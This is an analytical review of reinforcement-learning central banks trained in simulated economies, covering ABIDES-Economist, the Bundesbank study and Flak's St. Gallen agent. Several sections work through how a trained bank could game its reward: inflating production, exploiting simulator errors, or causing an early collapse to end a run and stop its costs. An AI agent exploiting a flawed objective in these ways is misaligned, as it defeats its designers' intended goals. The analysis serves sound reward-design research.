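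Under this reward, luck also changes how much inflation the bank should tolerate, because production effects multiply. A 1% rise in production offsets an inflation miss of 10.6 points when the shock factor is 1.5 at both firms, but only 4.7 points when it is two-thirds. The bank therefore has reason to care less about inflation in good times, although an economist would say that a productive year raises natural output and gives the bank no reason to change its view of inflation.

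### Interest without a payer and a run without a future

Nobody in the simulated economy pays the interest that households receive. The bank has no balance sheet, and the government doesn't fund the interest from taxes. The simulation applies an annual rate every quarter, so the sums become large. The example household that chooses the middle option every time saves $15,488 a quarter before interest. After ten years, it would have about $650,000 at the lowest rate and about $2.25 million at the highest.

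In a real economy, creating money on this scale would push up spending and prices. In this simulation, a household can spend at most $21,888 a quarter however rich it is, because it can buy no more than 24 units from each firm. So if the bank finds that holding the rate at either end of its range raises production, it can do so for ten years without a penalty. The reward also doesn't penalize changes in the rate, unlike the one Wang and colleagues used in their fitted simulator.

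The run stops after 40 quarters, and nothing after that affects the reward. A rate set at the end of quarter 39 affects hours in quarter 40 but prices only in quarter 41, so for that one decision the bank gains from higher production with no penalty for inflation. A price rise normally stays in the annual ratio for four quarters, so one shortly before the end is also penalized less, and one in the final quarter counts only once.

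This incentive is weak because it affects so few decisions, and the bank would struggle to act on it. The bank observes five quarters of prices and the latest production, but not the date. It can't reliably infer the date from them, because production tends to drift with the shock factor and prices have no fixed trend. The end of a run would have longer-lasting effects if the bank could influence when it came, but the run length is fixed.

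### What an interest rate on savings can reach

The bank sets only the rate households earn on their savings, while hours, purchases and prices depend on how the other agents respond. If the rate had no effect on production, the production term would be a constant plus noise, and the best rule would be the one that controls inflation, however small the inflation term. The important quantity is therefore how much production changes when the bank moves the rate, compared with how much inflation changes. The size of the production term alone doesn't prove there is a problem.

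Suppose production rises by k% for each point by which inflation departs from its target. The departure that maximizes the reward is then

λk / (1 − λk²)

With k = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the best departure from the target is 2.5 points. A very weak effect on production, 0.1% for each point of inflation, is therefore enough to move the best inflation rate from 2% to 4.5%. With k = 1, the best departure is 33 points. At k = 2 the denominator is zero and there is no best departure, so the bank gains by pushing inflation as far as the simulator allows. The formula assumes that the response stays linear at any inflation rate, which the lists of hours and prices rule out, but it shows that the reward can distort the bank's choice even when the bank has little influence on production.

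The distortion could lower inflation. In this simulator, more work means more unsold goods, and a firm with a large stock has a reason to cut its price. If that effect dominates, the bank that maximizes its reward would accept inflation below 2%, or falling prices. The ratio also makes the penalty for missing the target smaller when prices fall than when they rise. This result would differ from inflation bias, the above-target inflation that economists usually expect from a bank that wants too much output.

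Dwarakanath and colleagues suggest that households work longer when the interest rate falls, to make up for lost interest, but their formula for the household's reward gives reason to doubt that this effect is large. The normalised version divides savings by a household's normal quarterly earnings and then by the average price, which makes savings a very small number. For a household with $300,000 in savings, a move from the highest rate to the lowest costs $16,500 in interest but lowers that quarter's reward by only about 0.01, while working normal hours at both firms lowers it by 1. Because the household doesn't recover the lost savings, the full effect over the rest of the run is larger, perhaps 25% of the reduction from working normal hours for one quarter. That is still a modest reason to work more, since the smallest available increase, from 480 to 720 hours at one firm, lowers the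 reward by 0.625.

This calculation assumes the formula is correct as printed, and trained households don't always do what maximizes their reward. If the calculation is roughly right, the bank has little control over production or inflation, and many weaknesses of the bank's reward would not show up in this simulator.

An interest rate that strongly affects the economy can also cause problems. *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (2015) simulated an economy in which a central bank adjusts its rate to steer inflation and employment. The bank's policy was ineffective when households and firms barely responded to the rate, but it could cause wild oscillations when they responded strongly. The bank succeeded as long as it moved the rate slowly enough and its targets were not too far from the economy's natural state.

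That last condition is worrying for the J.P. Morgan design. The 2015 bank followed a fixed rule with numerical targets, but the J.P. Morgan reward includes a production term with no target, so the bank can always increase its reward by raising production. If someone made the households in ABIDES-Economist more sensitive to interest rates to make the simulation more realistic, the bank would gain both control over the economy and a stronger incentive to misuse it.

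### Which of these a trained bank might find

The most plausible way to raise the reward is to get households to work longer and let the extra goods pile up. The bank only has to push the interest rate steadily in one direction, production responds a quarter before prices do, and the gain can last for the whole run. A one-time price rise from $577 to $644 lowers the bank's reward by about 0.037 in total over the four quarters in which it affects the annual ratio. A lasting 1% gain in production would offset that loss in eight quarters.

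The reported behaviour partly fits this route. In both decisions that Dwarakanath and colleagues analysed, low production pushed the policy rate down. But the PSRO bank also tended to raise rates when inflation was high, so it had not fixed the rate at whichever end of its range produced the most work. The evidence is compatible with a bank that pursues both goals or with one that has little effect on either.

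It is nearly as plausible that the bank neglected inflation, though that would be a training failure rather than gaming. Luck in production changes the reward by 0.05 a quarter, while a two-point inflation miss lowers it by only 0.0004, so a bank could learn very little about inflation before training ends. But an inflation ratio of 1.5 lowers the reward by 0.23, about as much as the whole production term adds at the benchmark, so training should at least discourage the worst episodes if the bank can prevent them. The quarters of very high inflation under independent learning suggest that the bank could not prevent them or had not learned how.

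Deliberate swings in output seem less likely. The bank would have to alternate between high and low rates, and households would have to change their hours a great deal within a quarter, even though this would make them worse off. The PSRO bank moved its rate in large steps, but less often than the independently trained bank, and regular swings would require more frequent moves. Without published production figures from the same runs, nobody can tell whether its large moves made output swing.

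The price cycles are the least plausible form of gaming. The firms would have to produce them, since the bank doesn't set prices, and the bank would gain nothing compared with constant prices. They matter because a bank would have no reason to stop them if they arose on their own. The bank also can't shift all work to the farm, because the same policy rate applies to earnings from both firms. Wages, which the firms control, are a better explanation for any such shift.

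### A repaired reward

The simplest repair is to return to what Svensson wrote, with a penalty on the output gap and logarithms for inflation:

reward = −(ln π − ln 1.02)² − 0.25 × (production / natural output − 1)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Natural output should change with the shocks to firms rather than stay fixed. The designers know each firm's shock factor exactly in the simulator, so they can calculate natural output by multiplying each firm's factor by what it would make at normal hours and adding up the results. A good harvest then raises production and natural output together, and the bank receives no reward for it.

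The table compares the two rewards. Each entry is the change in the average quarterly reward relative to an economy with constant prices and production at the benchmark.

| Change | Published reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Production 1% higher | +0.005 | −0.000025 |
| Production alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 times the benchmark | +0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Same total hours, all at the farm | +0.57 | −0.17 |
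| Typical good shock at the farm | +0.05 | 0 |
| Annual price ratio of 2 | −0.96 | −0.45 |
| Annual price ratio of 0.5 | −0.27 | −0.51 |
| Both firms alternate between $188 and $456 | 0 | 0 |

Logarithms don't fix the weakness shown in the last row. Svensson's measure has the same weakness because it also compares prices four quarters apart. Adding a small penalty on the squared quarterly price change would fix this. The designers should also weight prices by what households buy, which would catch cases where farm prices soar while technology prices fall.

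The existing benchmark for normal hours assumes that each household works 480 hours, equivalent to a 40-hour week, at each of two firms, for a total of 80 hours a week. If natural output were based on that figure, the bank would treat an ordinary 40-hour week as a deep slump, with production 49% below its natural level. A better reference would be the hours households choose after they and the firms have trained with the policy rate fixed at a neutral level. That would still leave goods nobody can buy, because at normal hours the farm makes 20 times as much as its customers can request. The remedy for that is to change the simulator by making the farm less productive or lengthening the list of purchases.

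Other designers have avoided the open-ended bonus in different ways. Rawat describes a learned central bank for the eurozone, by Khundadze and Semmler (2025), that controls inflation, the output gap and debt. *EconGym* (2025), a collection of simulated economic tasks for training AI agents, gives its central bank this reward:

exp(−[(inflation − target)² + λ × (growth − target growth)²])

Its example targets are 2% for inflation and 5% for growth. The reward cannot exceed 1, and growth above the target lowers it, so the bank has no reason to push output up without limit.

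If inflation is written as a fraction in this formula, a miss of 20 percentage points lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.96, which would give the bank little signal to learn from. If it is written in percentage points, a miss of two points would already reduce the reward to 0.02, and the difference between missing by 10 points and by 20 would be negligible. Changing the units of both terms together only rescales a quadratic loss, but inside an exponential it changes the shape of the objective. Growth is also a poor substitute for the output gap, because an economy that has lost half its output earns the full growth score by growing 5% and loses points if it recovers faster.

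Removing output from the reward would stop the bank from chasing it, but could also make the economy less stable. In the simulated economy of *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners*, a bank with goals for both inflation and output kept the economy stable under a wider range of conditions than a bank with an inflation goal alone. This supports keeping output in the reward as a target, although the result comes from a different simulator and may not carry over.

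The interest payments also need fixing. Converting the annual rate to a quarterly one would reduce the highest rate from 5.75% to about 1.4% a quarter, and charging the interest to borrowers or taxpayers would give high rates a cost within the economy. Both changes would weaken or redirect the effect of the bank's interest rate, so the designers would need to check again how production and prices respond to it. The price list also needs smaller steps, because firms cannot produce 2% inflation with the current ones, whatever the bank's reward.

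Researchers could test this directly by training three banks, one with λ = 0, one with the published reward and one with the repaired reward, and retraining the households and firms alongside each. They would then compare inflation, hours and unsold stock. If the published reward leads to longer hours and larger stocks than λ = 0, the bank has found the most plausible of these routes. If all three banks behave alike, the savings rate probably has too little effect for the choice of reward to matter in this economy, and researchers can't use it to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

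## The Bundesbank study: a rule trained on a model of the US economy

ABIDES-Economist takes its discount factor from *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021), a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Hinterlang and Tänzer gave their agent a more conventional goal, which was to keep inflation near 2% and the output gap near zero, with no production term. To their knowledge, they were the first to use deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to find an interest-rate rule. Their nonlinear rules reduced the loss by more than 43% compared with the Federal Reserve's record from 1987 to 2007. That figure comes from a simulated economy that they estimated from 80 quarters of data, so it can be no more reliable than the simulation.

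### Two versions of the American economy

Hinterlang and Tänzer used quarterly US data from the third quarter of 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman of the Federal Reserve, to the second quarter of 2007, just before the financial crisis. They chose a period in which the Fed already pursued low inflation and set policy mainly through its interest rate. They built two simulators from these data, each with one equation for the output gap and one for inflation.

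In the first simulator both equations are linear. With rounded coefficients, they are:

gap = 0.38 + 0.91 × last gap − 0.14 × last inflation + 0.27 × last rate − 0.29 × rate two quarters ago

inflation = 0.10 − 0.07 × gap + 0.20 × last gap − 0.11 × gap two quarters ago + 1.30 × last inflation − 0.31 × inflation two quarters ago − 0.01 × last rate

The second simulator replaces each equation with a small neural network that takes the same inputs. A network can represent effects that change with the state of the economy, such as a rate rise that has a larger effect in a boom than in a slump. The output-gap network has three hidden nodes and the inflation network has four. Together they have 52 parameters, compared with 12 in the linear version.

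The networks fit the data better, with an average squared error 22% lower for the output gap and 48% lower for inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer set aside the last 15% of the quarters to guard against networks that merely memorise the data, and found a similar advantage in those quarters. But they had also used them to choose the number of nodes and to decide when to stop training, so this was not a fully independent test.

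### How the rule learns

The training method is an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. It trains two neural networks, separate from those in the simulator. The actor is the learned rule. The critic estimates the total future reward that follows from setting a particular rate in a particular state. Each simulated quarter starts in the usual way, with a slightly randomised rate, a new state and a reward. Three steps follow:

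1. The program stores the old state, the rate, the reward and the new state in a memory that holds 10,000 such records, then draws 64 records at random.
2. For each record, it adds the reward to 0.99 times the critic's estimate of what follows, and adjusts the critic towards that sum. If the reward was −2.5 and the critic expects −40 from then on, the sum is −42.1.
3. It uses the critic to work out whether a slightly higher or lower rate would have increased the total, and adjusts the actor a little in that direction.

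The estimates in step 2 come from slowly updated copies of the two networks. Without these copies, every adjustment to the critic would immediately change the number it was being trained to match.

Hinterlang and Tänzer trained linear rules, which have the same form as the Taylor rule, and nonlinear rules, which are neural networks. Some rules respond only to current inflation and the current output gap, while others also respond to the previous quarter's values. None of the rules can set an interest rate below zero.

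### The reward and the choice of a final rule

The reward for each quarter is

reward = −0.5 × (inflation − 2)² − 0.5 × (output gap)²

Hinterlang and Tänzer note that equal concern for inflation and unemployment would imply a weight of only 0.125 on the output gap, the same ratio as Svensson's ¼. They kept the weights equal, at 0.5 each, because another study had found that a larger weight on output improves welfare in a standard economic model.

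The Bundesbank study adds a second penalty during training. When either variable misses its target by more than two points, the reward falls by a further ten times the squared miss. An output gap of −2% lowers the reward by 2 points, but a gap of −2.1% lowers it by 2.2 plus 44.1, or about 46. That is about the same as 93 quarters with a gap of −1% combined. The extra penalty was meant to drive the economy away from bad states, but the published results leave it out, so they use a different objective from the one the agent was trained on. Under the training reward, moving the gap from −2.1% to −1.9% would outweigh almost any inflation miss of less than two points.

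Each episode starts from a pair of inflation and output-gap values drawn from the historical data. It ends after 50 quarters, or as soon as inflation is between 1.7% and 2.3% and the output gap is between −0.3% and 0.3%. Ending early also means the agent receives no further negative rewards. The agent therefore gets much more practice at bringing the economy back to target than at keeping it there.

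One training run has 500 episodes, and each episode yields a slightly different rule. Hinterlang and Tänzer kept a rule if its average reward was above −4 and its episode reached the target band after more than one quarter but before the time limit. For each remaining rule, they calculated the inflation and output gap at which the economy would settle without further shocks (the steady state) and scored them with the basic reward. They did this for ten critic sizes and picked the rule whose steady state scored highest, so each final linear rule was chosen from up to 5,000 candidates.

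A steady state contains no shocks, so this last step doesn't measure how well a rule handles them. Suppose the economy settles on target at an interest rate of 4%. A rule that raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and one that raises it by 3 points can both give 4% at the target, and both would get a perfect score. The selection therefore constrains the normal level of the rate much more than the strength of the response.

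### Replaying 1987 to 2007

Hinterlang and Tänzer evaluated the rules by replaying the historical period. They started each simulated economy in 1987, applied their estimated shocks for each quarter, and used a rule instead of the Fed's decisions to set the interest rate. They compared the results with those of three existing rules: the Taylor rule; the "balanced approach", which responds twice as strongly to the output gap; and an "inflation-tilting" rule, which raises the rate by 2 points for each point of inflation. The loss is the average of the two mean squared misses.

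| Who or what sets the rate | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (actual data) | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 1.93 | 4.41 |
| Balanced approach | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned linear rule, current values | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Learned linear rule, with previous quarter | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Learned nonlinear rule, current values | – | 1.04 |
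| Learned nonlinear rule, with previous quarter | – | 1.08 |

The learned rules in each column were trained in that column's economy. The well-known reductions in the loss, more than 35% for linear rules and more than 43% for nonlinear ones, are relative to the actual data and apply only in the network economy. In the linear economy, the learned rules reduced the loss by 6% and 2%.

Nearly all of the improvement in the network economy is in output. The best nonlinear rule lowered the mean squared output gap from 2.98 to 1.35, but the mean squared inflation miss only from 0.84 to 0.74. The size of the overall improvement therefore depends on how much weight the reward gives to output. With Svensson's weight of ¼ on the output gap, the loss in the same simulated histories would fall by 32% under the best nonlinear rule, 30% under the best linear rule and 27% under the balanced approach, a formula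 that needs no training. Rules trained with that weight might do better, but among the published rules, nonlinearity would give almost no advantage.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Fed. The learned rules respond to output gaps that statisticians calculated years later from revised data, while the Fed had to rely on the estimates available at the time.

### Scores that come from the simulator's errors

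A learned rule can score well because it is good at monetary policy or because it exploits a mistake in the simulator. The linear economy has such a mistake. Solving its two published equations shows that if the bank holds its interest rate one point higher forever, inflation eventually settles 0.35 points lower and the output gap 0.36 points higher. Economists expect high interest rates to reduce output for a while and to have little effect on it in the long run, but in this model they raise it permanently.

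This happens because a higher rate slightly reduces inflation, and lower inflation slightly raises output. Neither coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standards, and if either were zero, the lasting effect on output would be negative.

The learned rule benefits from this chain. By the same calculation, under the learned rule that uses only current values, the linear economy settles at an interest rate of 6.1%, with 2.0% inflation and an output gap of almost zero. Under the Taylor rule, it settles at a rate of 4.5%, with 2.5% inflation and a gap of −0.6%. The learned rule does better on both goals by keeping the rate 1.6 percentage points higher. The replay fits this explanation, since the learned rules set higher rates than the Fed on average and also produced higher output. Hinterlang and Tänzer take the high rates before the financial crisis as support for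 John Taylor's argument that the Fed had kept rates too low for too long. But these equations would lead to high rates in any period, so the high rates before the crisis add little to that argument.

When the output gap is negative in the network economy, a higher interest rate raises inflation and a recovery in output lowers it, the reverse of the usual effects. Hinterlang and Tänzer trace this to the 1990s, when output recovered while cheaper computers helped to bring inflation down. The network had no data on computers, so training fitted the pattern to the variables it did have.

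This peculiarity largely explains the Taylor rule's poor result. In 1990, the simulated economy had inflation of about 3% and an output gap of about −2%. For those values, the Taylor rule sets a rate of 4.5% and the balanced approach sets 3.5%. In the network economy, the higher rate raised inflation, which reduced output, and inflation kept rising as output kept falling. Hinterlang and Tänzer conclude that the Taylor rule responds too weakly to output and tends to fail in nonlinear economies. A faulty simulator seems more likely, because Taylor's formula closely tracked the Fed's real decisions from 1987 to 1992 and no such spiral followed.

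The normal level of interest rates also differs between the two economies. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, both linear rules trained in the linear economy set a rate of 6.2%, while those trained in the network economy set about 3.6%. The data and the reward were the same, so the 2.6-point difference comes mainly from the choice of equations. The paper does not report testing any rule in the economy it was not trained in, but the linear equations are simple enough to calculate where a rule would settle. In the linear economy, the network-trained rule that uses current values would settle at 2.7% inflation and an output gap of −0.8%, further from both targets than the Taylor rule.

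Searching through thousands of rules makes such errors matter more. Each rule's score in the simulator is its true quality plus an error that can be positive or negative. Choosing the rule with the highest score favours rules with positive errors, so the chosen rule's score will usually be too high, even if the simulator is right on average. The replay could not show this, because the equations, the starting points for training and the shocks for the test all came from the same 80 quarters.

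### The Lucas critique and the reply

According to the Lucas critique (1976), even a simulator that describes the past perfectly can give wrong predictions once a central bank changes its behaviour. The coefficients in equations like those above partly reflect what people expected at the time, and those expectations depended partly on what the central bank did. A new rule can change expectations and so make the old coefficients wrong.

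Suppose a central bank has always acted quickly against inflation, so that half of any deviation from its 2% target disappears each quarter. Workers and firms know this, so they seek only modest wage and price increases after a shock. A researcher who fits an equation to the data will find that inflation of 4% tends to fall to 3% and then to 2.5%. An agent trained on that equation may learn that inflation falls by itself, without an increase in the interest rate. If a real central bank followed the agent's rule, workers and firms would notice that the bank had stopped fighting inflation. They would seek larger increases, and inflation would persist.

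The critique grew out of a dispute about whether a government could exploit people's mistakes. Shi (2025) recounts in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?* that some models in the 1960s and 1970s assumed people forecast inflation only from its recent past. In such a model, a government could keep unemployment low by creating money ever faster, because people's forecasts would always lag behind inflation. Lucas and others instead assumed that people understand the economy and anticipate policy, which is called rational expectations.

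In Shi's experiment, a simulated household learned by trial and error while the growth rate of money rose from 0% to 1% per period. A household that experimented a lot cut its money holdings by 25%, and inflation settled at 1%, while one that experimented less cut them by 22%, and inflation settled at around 1.5%. The effect of the policy change depended on how the household learned, which a simulator with fixed coefficients leaves out.

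Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the critique applies to their replay. They expect its effect to be small because the new rules keep the inflation target, the Fed was already practising a form of inflation targeting throughout the period, and people may be slow to change their expectations. This defence is reasonable for a small adjustment to the Fed's behaviour, but weaker for a rule that keeps interest rates noticeably higher for two decades. It is also weaker for one of the nonlinear rules, which sets *lower* rates when inflation is above target and the economy is overheating. Households that understood this nonlinear rule could reasonably expect more inflation in a boom. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that training may never have included such conditions, since inflation peaked at 4.2% in their data.

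### Eleven other economies

Hinterlang and Tänzer's stronger reply to the Lucas critique is to test the rules in 11 models by other economists. In most of these models, households and firms plan ahead and know the central bank's rule, so their expectations and behaviour change when the rule does, as the critique requires. An older model by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson is purely backward-looking, so it can't help to answer the critique. Hinterlang and Tänzer put each rule into each model, calculated how much inflation and the output gap would vary, and divided the results by those for the Taylor rule. The table shows averages over the models, and a figure below 1 is an improvement on the Taylor rule.

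| Rule | Variance of inflation | Variance of output gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-tilting rule | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Balanced approach | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Trained in linear economy, current values | 0.43 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Trained in linear economy, with previous quarter | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Trained in network economy, current values | 1.54 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Trained in network economy, with previous quarter | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

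The best linear rule in the network economy was the worst in the new test, with 54% more inflation variance than the Taylor rule. The rule with the best average came from the linear economy, where it had barely improved on the Fed. High scores in the fitted simulators therefore poorly predicted performance elsewhere.

Only one learned rule stabilised both inflation and output better than the Taylor rule. It came from the network economy and also used the previous quarter's values. This is evidence that training in a fitted simulator can produce a rule that works in economies with forward-looking people. But its average of 0.81 is only slightly better than the 0.85 of the inflation-tilting rule, which economists wrote by hand. In the three models from before the financial crisis, the learned rule was no better than the Taylor rule.

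The test left out the nonlinear rules, because most of the models are linear or linearised and can't easily accommodate them. The paper's most striking result, the reduction of more than 43%, therefore has no support outside the economy in which the rules were trained. The test also left out the lower limit of zero on interest rates, the constant in each rule, and the steady state, which had been the basis for choosing the rules. It measured how far inflation varied around its normal level, but not whether that level was 2%, so it can't show whether a normal interest rate is 6.2% or 3.6%.

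The paper has a 2024 version, which Flak lists as a working paper. Rawat describes that version and reports that the learned rules had smaller variances of inflation and output than the Taylor benchmarks across the 11 models. In the 2021 averages, this is true of only one of the four learned rules.

### Later work on fitted economies

Later researchers have changed the learning method, the goals and the people in the economy. Wang and colleagues compared nine methods, and tabular Q-learning came first. It uses a simple table that divides the possible states of the economy into 1,512 boxes. A version with fewer boxes, more possible rate changes and 10,000 training episodes did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coarse boxes suited a simple linear economy, where a flexible neural network had little extra to learn.

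The choice of method mattered less than the ranking implies, because interest rates had limited influence in this economy. Never changing the rate produced an average quarterly loss only 15% higher than the best learned rule did. Even that rule typically missed the inflation target by about three percentage points (a mean squared miss of 8.6). The Lucas critique is also a more serious problem here than for Hinterlang and Tänzer, because the data run from 1955 to 2025. One set of coefficients has to cover the high inflation of the 1970s, the steadier decades that followed and the years of near-zero interest rates, even though the Fed behaved very differently in each.

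*European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning* (Khundadze and Semmler, 2025) models the euro area as a northern and a southern group of countries. A single planner coordinates monetary and fiscal policy and tries to keep inflation, the output gap and public debt near their targets. A higher interest rate may bring inflation down, but it also makes government borrowing more expensive, so the debt target gives the planner a reason to accept some extra inflation when debt is high.

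The paper compares the learning algorithm soft actor-critic with a standard engineering method that uses the model's equations to plan several periods ahead. The algorithm's solutions were comparable to the standard method's and in some cases better. Both methods worked on the same model, so the comparison is evidence of how well they solve it, not of whether the model is right. Full cooperation is also a strong assumption, because euro-area governments set their own budgets and the European Central Bank is independent of them.

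In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), economists at the Bank of England and several universities train the household instead of the central bank. The central bank's interest-rate rule and the government's tax rule stay fixed. The household knows its own preferences but nothing about how the economy works. The economy has two possible resting points, one at the inflation target and one, known as a liquidity trap, with very low inflation and interest rates.

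In earlier models of learning, households estimated simple statistical forecasts and could settle at one of these resting points only under certain combinations of policy, such as when the central bank responded strongly to inflation and the government raised taxes enough to control its debt. The household in Chen and colleagues' model could find all the resting points under any combination. When the central bank responded strongly to inflation, the household usually ended up at the target, even though it would have been better off in the trap.

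However, it learned slowly and did not always stay at its solution, so the researchers had to stop training early. This is a practical obstacle to Hinterlang and Tänzer's proposed remedy for the Lucas critique, which is to train a central bank together with households that also learn. If the households keep drifting after they find a good response, the bank's reward will change for reasons unrelated to its interest rate. Stopping training early would hide the drift, but the final rule would then depend partly on when the researchers stopped.

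## The St. Gallen artificial policymaker: smoothing, stopping rules and cautious output

In a draft from April 2025, Flak, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, follows the Bundesbank study in training a central bank on equations fitted to American data and penalising output gaps in both directions. Flak adds a penalty for changing the interest rate and a rule that stops a run when the economy collapses. The trained bank beat the Taylor rule in its simulator while keeping output slightly below its natural level. Flak suggests that the bank learned to hold output down as insurance against inflation, but a quirk in the simulator's arithmetic is part of the explanation.

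### An economy with a kink in expectations

Flak fitted the simulator to quarterly data from 1969 to 2024. Leaving out the random shocks, demand and supply follow these equations:

gap = 0.92 × last gap − 0.10 × (last rate − expected inflation − natural rate)

inflation = 0.67 × expected inflation + 0.39 × last inflation + 0.25 × gap

The natural rate is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains spending. It drifts at random, and the main version of the agent can't observe it. The policy rate can't go below zero. It is also a weak tool, since raising it by one point lowers the next quarter's output gap by 0.10 points and that quarter's inflation by only 0.025 points.

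The nonlinearity is in expected inflation, a weighted average of the 2% target and last quarter's inflation. When inflation is below target, people put nearly all the weight on the target. Above 2%, the weight on last quarter's inflation jumps to 0.77. After a quarter of 1% inflation people expect 1.9%, but after a quarter of 3% they expect 2.8%. High inflation therefore persists unless the bank reduces output to bring it down, while low inflation mostly returns to target on its own. Flak cites surveys in which households and firms rarely expect prices to fall. However, compared with a straight line, the kink reduces the squared errors in predicting forecasters' expectations by only about 1%.

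### The loss and the training

The reward is the negative of this loss:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + 4 × (output gap)² + 2 × (change in policy rate)²

Flak chose the weights so that each of the three goals would contribute about a third of the Taylor rule's loss in the simulator. This choice doesn't show that society values the goals in these proportions. The weight of 4 on the output gap is 16 times the ¼ that Svensson derived for the Federal Reserve.

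The learned rule is a neural network that takes inflation, the output gap and the previous policy rate as inputs. Flak trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that relies on a critic, as does the one in the Bundesbank study. PPO raises the probability of choices that turn out better than the critic predicted, but it limits each update by giving no further gain for changing a choice's probability by more than 20% in one round.

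Training took about 10 million simulated quarters. During the last tenth, Flak repeatedly tested the current rule in 1,250 runs and kept the version with the highest reward. The method worked well in a simplified economy for which Flak could derive the best rule mathematically. In that economy, the trained bank typically missed its inflation target by 2.48 points, compared with 2.47 for the best rule and 2.54 for a Taylor rule.

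### What the rate-change term does

The penalty squares each change, so spreading a rise over several quarters reduces the total. A two-point rise in a single quarter incurs a penalty of 2 × 2² = 8, while eight quarterly rises of a quarter point incur a total of 1.

Without this term, a bank that cared only about inflation would raise the policy rate by about 35 percentage points for each point of excess inflation, according to Flak's formula with the fitted coefficients and the high weight on past inflation. The rise is so large because about 0.85 of that point would otherwise remain in the next quarter, and each point on the rate removes only 0.025. The output penalty would rule out this extreme, since a 35-point rise would open an output gap of more than 3%, but it would still allow abrupt moves.

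Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for the US policy rate from the start of 2006, using a different model fitted to American data. Their basic loss weights inflation and the output gap equally and ignores rate changes. To make the best path at least as smooth as the Fed's actual path, they had to add a penalty on rate changes with a weight of 4.95.

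Flak's weight of 2 is also too low to reproduce the Fed's gradualism. The learned rule's quarterly rate changes have a standard deviation of 1.62 points, compared with 0.85 for the Fed since 1954 and 0.45 since 1990. In the economy of Wang and colleagues, the penalty on rate changes adds only 0.016 to an average quarterly loss of about 11, because the short list of permitted moves already prevents large changes.

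A designer can also build smoothing into the rule. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of urban development, gives its central bank a Taylor rule that sets each new rate at 80% of the old rate plus 20% of the rate the formula gives. Without this, rates swung implausibly after small shocks. But built-in smoothing applies in a crisis too. Flak tested a similar rule, with 85% of the weight on the old rate, and its total loss was 29% higher than the ordinary Taylor rule's. In a version of the economy where expectations could become completely detached from the target, 34% of the smoothed rule's runs ended in an inflationary or deflationary spiral. A penalty in the reward is more flexible because the agent can still move quickly when waiting would reduce its reward more than the penalty would.

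However, the penalty is a proxy for the concerns that may lead central banks to move gradually, such as doubts about their models or fear of upsetting financial markets. Flak's simulator has no financial markets, so it can't represent the second concern.

### When collapse ends the run

Flak's runs last up to 500 quarters but stop early if inflation or deflation spirals out of control. Stopping saves training time, but it gives an agent with only negative rewards a reason to cause a collapse. If every quarter costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost of continuing forever is

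1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Over 500 quarters, the discounted loss from good behaviour is 99.3. An agent that could end the run immediately without penalty would avoid almost all of it. If wrecking the economy instead took ten quarters, with a loss of 5 in each, the discounted loss would be about 48, still less than half the loss from good behaviour. To remove the incentive, an exit penalty would have to exceed 56 in this case, and about 100 if the agent could cause an instant collapse.

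Flak subtracts a penalty from the last reward when a run ends in collapse. The researcher chooses the size of the penalty, and the draft doesn't report the one used. It would have to be in proportion to the other losses. The published standard deviations imply a loss of roughly 20 a quarter under either the Taylor rule or the learned rule, which adds up to about 2,000 over a long run.

The quadratic loss itself provides some protection, because the bank incurs large losses before the economy collapses. If the bank cuts the rate from Flak's starting value of 6% to zero and keeps it there, then by the simulator's equations, without shocks, inflation reaches 15% in the fifteenth quarter. By then the discounted loss has passed 2,000. Wrecking the economy this way would therefore benefit the bank only if the run stopped at an inflation rate below 15% and the exit penalty was small.

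Two of Flak's training runs in a simpler, linear economy suggest that the incentives there favored good policy. The first agent began with a rule that set negative rates and caused inflationary spirals, and it had hardly changed after 50 million simulated quarters. Flak attributes this apparent preference for collapse to a lack of experimentation. A second agent, with the same starting rule but a stronger incentive to experiment, found a good rule and abandoned the spirals.

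Robotics researchers have observed the exploit itself. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a program had to balance a simulated pendulum, and the run ended if the pendulum tipped too far. When the program was scored with costs instead of positive rewards, there was a false optimum where it tipped the pendulum over to stop the costs. The paper recommends a penalty for ending the run early, a bonus for every step the run continues, or a formula that turns costs into rewards between 0 and 1. EconGym's central-bank reward also turns costs into rewards in that range.

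A bonus can create the opposite problem. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which rule is best if the run has a fixed length, but it can if the agent can influence the length. With a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 2 per quarter, the agent gains from prolonging even a very bad run. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes a pair that detects built-in preferences for short or long runs. Every step is worth +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with such a bias does well in one and badly in the other, and a researcher who tested it only where it did well would mistake the bias for skill.

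In the Bundesbank study, where runs ended near the targets, the incentive to end a run early encouraged the intended behaviour.

### How much better than the Taylor rule

Flak reports losses 10–50% below those of Taylor rules, depending on the setting. The table shows the main comparison and two variants, one with linear expectations and one with a stronger nonlinearity. The middle columns give standard deviations in percentage points.

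| Economy and rule | Inflation | Output gap | Rate changes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, Taylor rule | 2.63 | 1.28 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Fitted, learned rule | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
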